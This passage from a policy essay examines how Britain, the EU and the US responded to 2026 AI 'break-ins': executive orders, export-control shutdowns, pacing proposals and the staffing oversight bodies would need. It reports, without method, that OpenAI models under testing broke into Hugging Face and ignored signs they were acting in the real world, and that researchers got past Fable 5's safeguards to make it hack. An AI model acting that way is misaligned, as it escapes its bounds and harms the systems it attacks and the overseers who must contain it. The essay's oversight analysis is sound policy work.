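The committee also rejects the idea that oversight and adoption compete. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade, and argues that this will not happen if people do not trust AI. Trust may be less decisive than the committee thinks, since more than a billion people already use AI. Hospitals and banks have more to lose from an unreliable model than individuals do, so the committee's argument is stronger for them.

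Parliament had been asking ministers about the break-ins since early September. On 4 September, the chair of the House of Commons science committee wrote to ask whether developers' voluntary commitments were still enough. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the business committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he did not promise a law. On 13 October the business committee questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety, then put their evidence to four developers, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The government proposed its cyber security amendment about a week later.

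### American control without published rules

President Trump signed executive order 14409 on 2 June 2026, before the break-ins became public. He was responding to Anthropic's announcement in April that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the NSA to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create compulsory licensing.

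An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The test is also limited to cyber security, so a model that could help somebody design a pathogen but was poor at hacking might never count as covered.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a model anyway. It used export controls to make Anthropic cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Amazon researchers had reportedly got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform hacking tasks. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check users' nationality, so it suspended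 both models for everyone.

Anthropic replied that other models already available could do the same things, and more than a hundred cyber security leaders agreed in an open letter. Fable 5 came back 19 days after the order, in return for Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The negotiations were private.

The effect spread to OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI launched it only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and a broad launch had to wait until officials approved it in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers can no longer treat the voluntary scheme as voluntary. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that agrees with the Center on little else, complained that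 nobody knew what had made these models too dangerous to release.

The scheme is also secret. The administration finalised it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but had not published it by mid-October. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and do not take developers' money, do the assessments and leave the decision to the agencies.

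The US government can therefore stop AI models quickly, but it has no public criteria for doing so. Speed would be valuable in a real emergency, and some of the evidence may have to stay secret. But a government could also use this power to punish a company, and outsiders could not tell the difference. The Atlantic Council suggests requiring officials to send Congress a written finding within 48 hours and having emergency orders expire after 30 days unless officials produce new evidence. Under these rules, the Fable 5 order would not have reached its expiry date, but the government would have had to explain it to Congress.

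### Did the warnings build anything?

After the break-ins, companies and governments made many commitments. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension removes one cause of the problem, but the company can reverse it without asking anyone.

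*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, makes the most detailed proposal. Amodei wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic could gain from rules that slow its rivals, but government evaluators inside the company would also expose it to more scrutiny than it faces now.

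The plan would require a government that already had the evaluators, because a 90-day wait protects the public only if someone uses it to examine the stronger model.

International promises were vaguer. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. If the signatories share alerts, smaller governments will learn of break-ins sooner than they did in July.

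The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, held their own talks. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but Trump gave no details. The US treasury secretary said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). An incident channel could be useful in a crisis, but only if each government learns of incidents from its own companies, and no general US law ensures this.

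By early December the break-ins had led to little new oversight capacity. The AI Office used powers that legislators had approved two years earlier. Britain's amendment would create a real power but was not yet law. The American order came before the break-ins, and over the same months CAISSI lost a second director. Two new bills in Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, have not yet become law.

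Five months is a short time to judge by. The US Congress took eight months to pass its drug law after the poisonings of 1937, even with a bill already waiting. Parliament and Congress also have drafts and detailed recommendations, which is more than most governments have after an accident. But the break-ins differ from the events that usually prompted governments to act in the past, because nobody died and the victims were companies that could repair the damage.

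### Building time against technical pace

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could enforce its rules on general-purpose models from August 2026, 64 months later. One way to judge that delay is against the growth in computing power, which developers need to train and run models. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year.

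If that rate continues, quarterly supply after *t* years will be 2.5 to the power *t* times its starting level. A body that needs two years to hire its staff will therefore begin work when supply is about six times (2.5 × 2.5) what its planners saw. The table shows the same calculation for other delays.

| Delay | What took or would take that long | Growth in quarterly chip supply |
|---|---|---|
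| 3 months | The longest wait in Amodei's plan | 1.3 times |
| 9 months | The AI Office's unsuccessful search for an adviser | 2 times |
| 2 years | AISI's growth to about 250 staff | 6 times |
| 64 months | The AI Act, from proposal to enforcement of its rules on general-purpose models | About 130 times |

The last figure is only an illustration, because chip supply did not grow steadily. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Counting from April 2021 is also harsh on the EU, because the original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models and legislators added them during the negotiations. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the delay was about 44 months. At 2.5-fold growth a year, chip supply would still have increased 29-fold in that time.

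A sixfold increase in computing power over two years doesn't necessarily mean the overseer needs six times as many people. A developer may use much of the increase to serve more customers with a model that testers have already examined. But the number of AI agents that could run at once may be rising even faster. Capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026). Agents that can act on real computers did the damage in 2026, so having more of them creates more chances for something to go wrong.

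### Could a small body be enough?

Only a handful of companies make frontier models, which is the best reason to think governments can still catch up. Suppose five developers each release four important models a year, and testing each model takes six people one month. The 20 tests would take 120 person-months, which 11 people could do in a year if each worked 11 months. Releases tend to come close together, so a sensible government might hire three times as many people, or 33 testers. That is fewer than the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit in July 2026.

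These numbers are invented, but they show that testing releases is manageable. Thirty-three people could not inspect every employer that uses hiring software. If each developer doubled its releases, the body would need 66 people, which a rich country could still afford.

The calculation leaves out everything that happens before release. OpenAI's models were in testing when they broke into Hugging Face, and an oversight body that visited once per release would have missed the break-in. Continuous monitoring of development would require people inside each company or a steady supply of its records, as well as staff who could spot unusual log entries. Outsiders would often have to rely on the developer's own engineers to explain what they were seeing.

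Whistleblower protection matters more in frontier AI than in most industries. A drug reviewer can keep a drug off the market by rejecting its application for lack of evidence, as the FDA's Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. But some of the danger from a frontier model arises while employees are still working on it, and one of them may be the first to see it.

Some mistakes will also be impossible to undo. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did within hours in June. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model itself, so anyone can copy it and nobody can recall the copies. The Commons committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more of these models, which are cheap to adopt and hard to control once released. The only useful check on these models comes before publication, so a regulator that is a year late will have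 missed every one published that year.

A late overseer can therefore still do good work on models that companies keep on their own computers. It is far less likely to succeed with models that anyone can download, or with a loss of control so serious that people could not stop a model. The likelihood of such a loss remains uncertain, even after the break-ins. But in the break-ins, models ignored signs that they were acting in the real world, which makes it harder to assume that developers would notice a more serious failure in time.

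### Preparing before the rules are complete

Governments can build capacity before they agree on every rule. The EU did this when its duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. During that year, the European Commission says, the office received information from developers and discussed with them how to assess and reduce risks. It knew something about the companies when its enforcement powers began, which may explain why it could send detailed questions within three weeks.

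Britain went further with AISI but did not take the legal step. The Atlantic Council's proposal for the United States would connect testing to legal enforcement. CAISSI would review models, and the bureau that enforces export controls could restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISSI. The proposal's warning about disclosure also applies to Britain. Companies may tell testers less if what they volunteer can trigger a penalty, so the threshold for a review should not depend on voluntary disclosures.

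Governments can also write some duties to apply only once a model gains a certain capability. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends "if-then" triggers, under which stricter controls start automatically once a model shows a certain ability or an incident shows a certain pattern. Legislators could, for example, decide now that any model able to break into a defended test network must stay off the internet until outside experts have checked its containment. The rule would restrict no one until a model had that ability, which should ease much of the worry about regulating too early.

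A trigger based only on training computation, such as California's threshold, is easier to apply but will miss some models. Xavier points out that developers now make models much more capable by refining them after the main training and giving them more computing power when they answer. A trigger based on ability avoids this problem, but somebody has to measure the ability, and developers may put off a test that would bring them new duties. The American order already contains such a trigger, but its weakness is that the NSA keeps the threshold secret and developers choose whether to take part. Xavier's paper synthesizes other people's work and does not test how such triggers perform.

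States without frontier developers have the hardest task, because the companies are outside their territory and may not care much about a small market. Pooling oversight solves part of this problem. The AI Office in effect oversees frontier AI for 27 countries, most of which could never have hired such a team themselves, and companies answer its questions because they want to sell to all 27. Twenty governments elsewhere could match AISI's annual budget of about $80 million by each contributing $4 million a year to a similar office.

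Money would not be enough without access to the models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether the secret American framework lets developers share their models with other governments. The June export controls covered all foreign nationals, so read literally they would have shut out testers at AISI. The Commons committee is gathering evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which Britain could pursue through its G20 presidency in 2027. A convention that guaranteed signatories test results and prompt news of incidents would help countries such as Ghana more than a laboratory of their own would. Until one exists, a small state can refuse to buy a model for its public services unless the developer shares independent test results.
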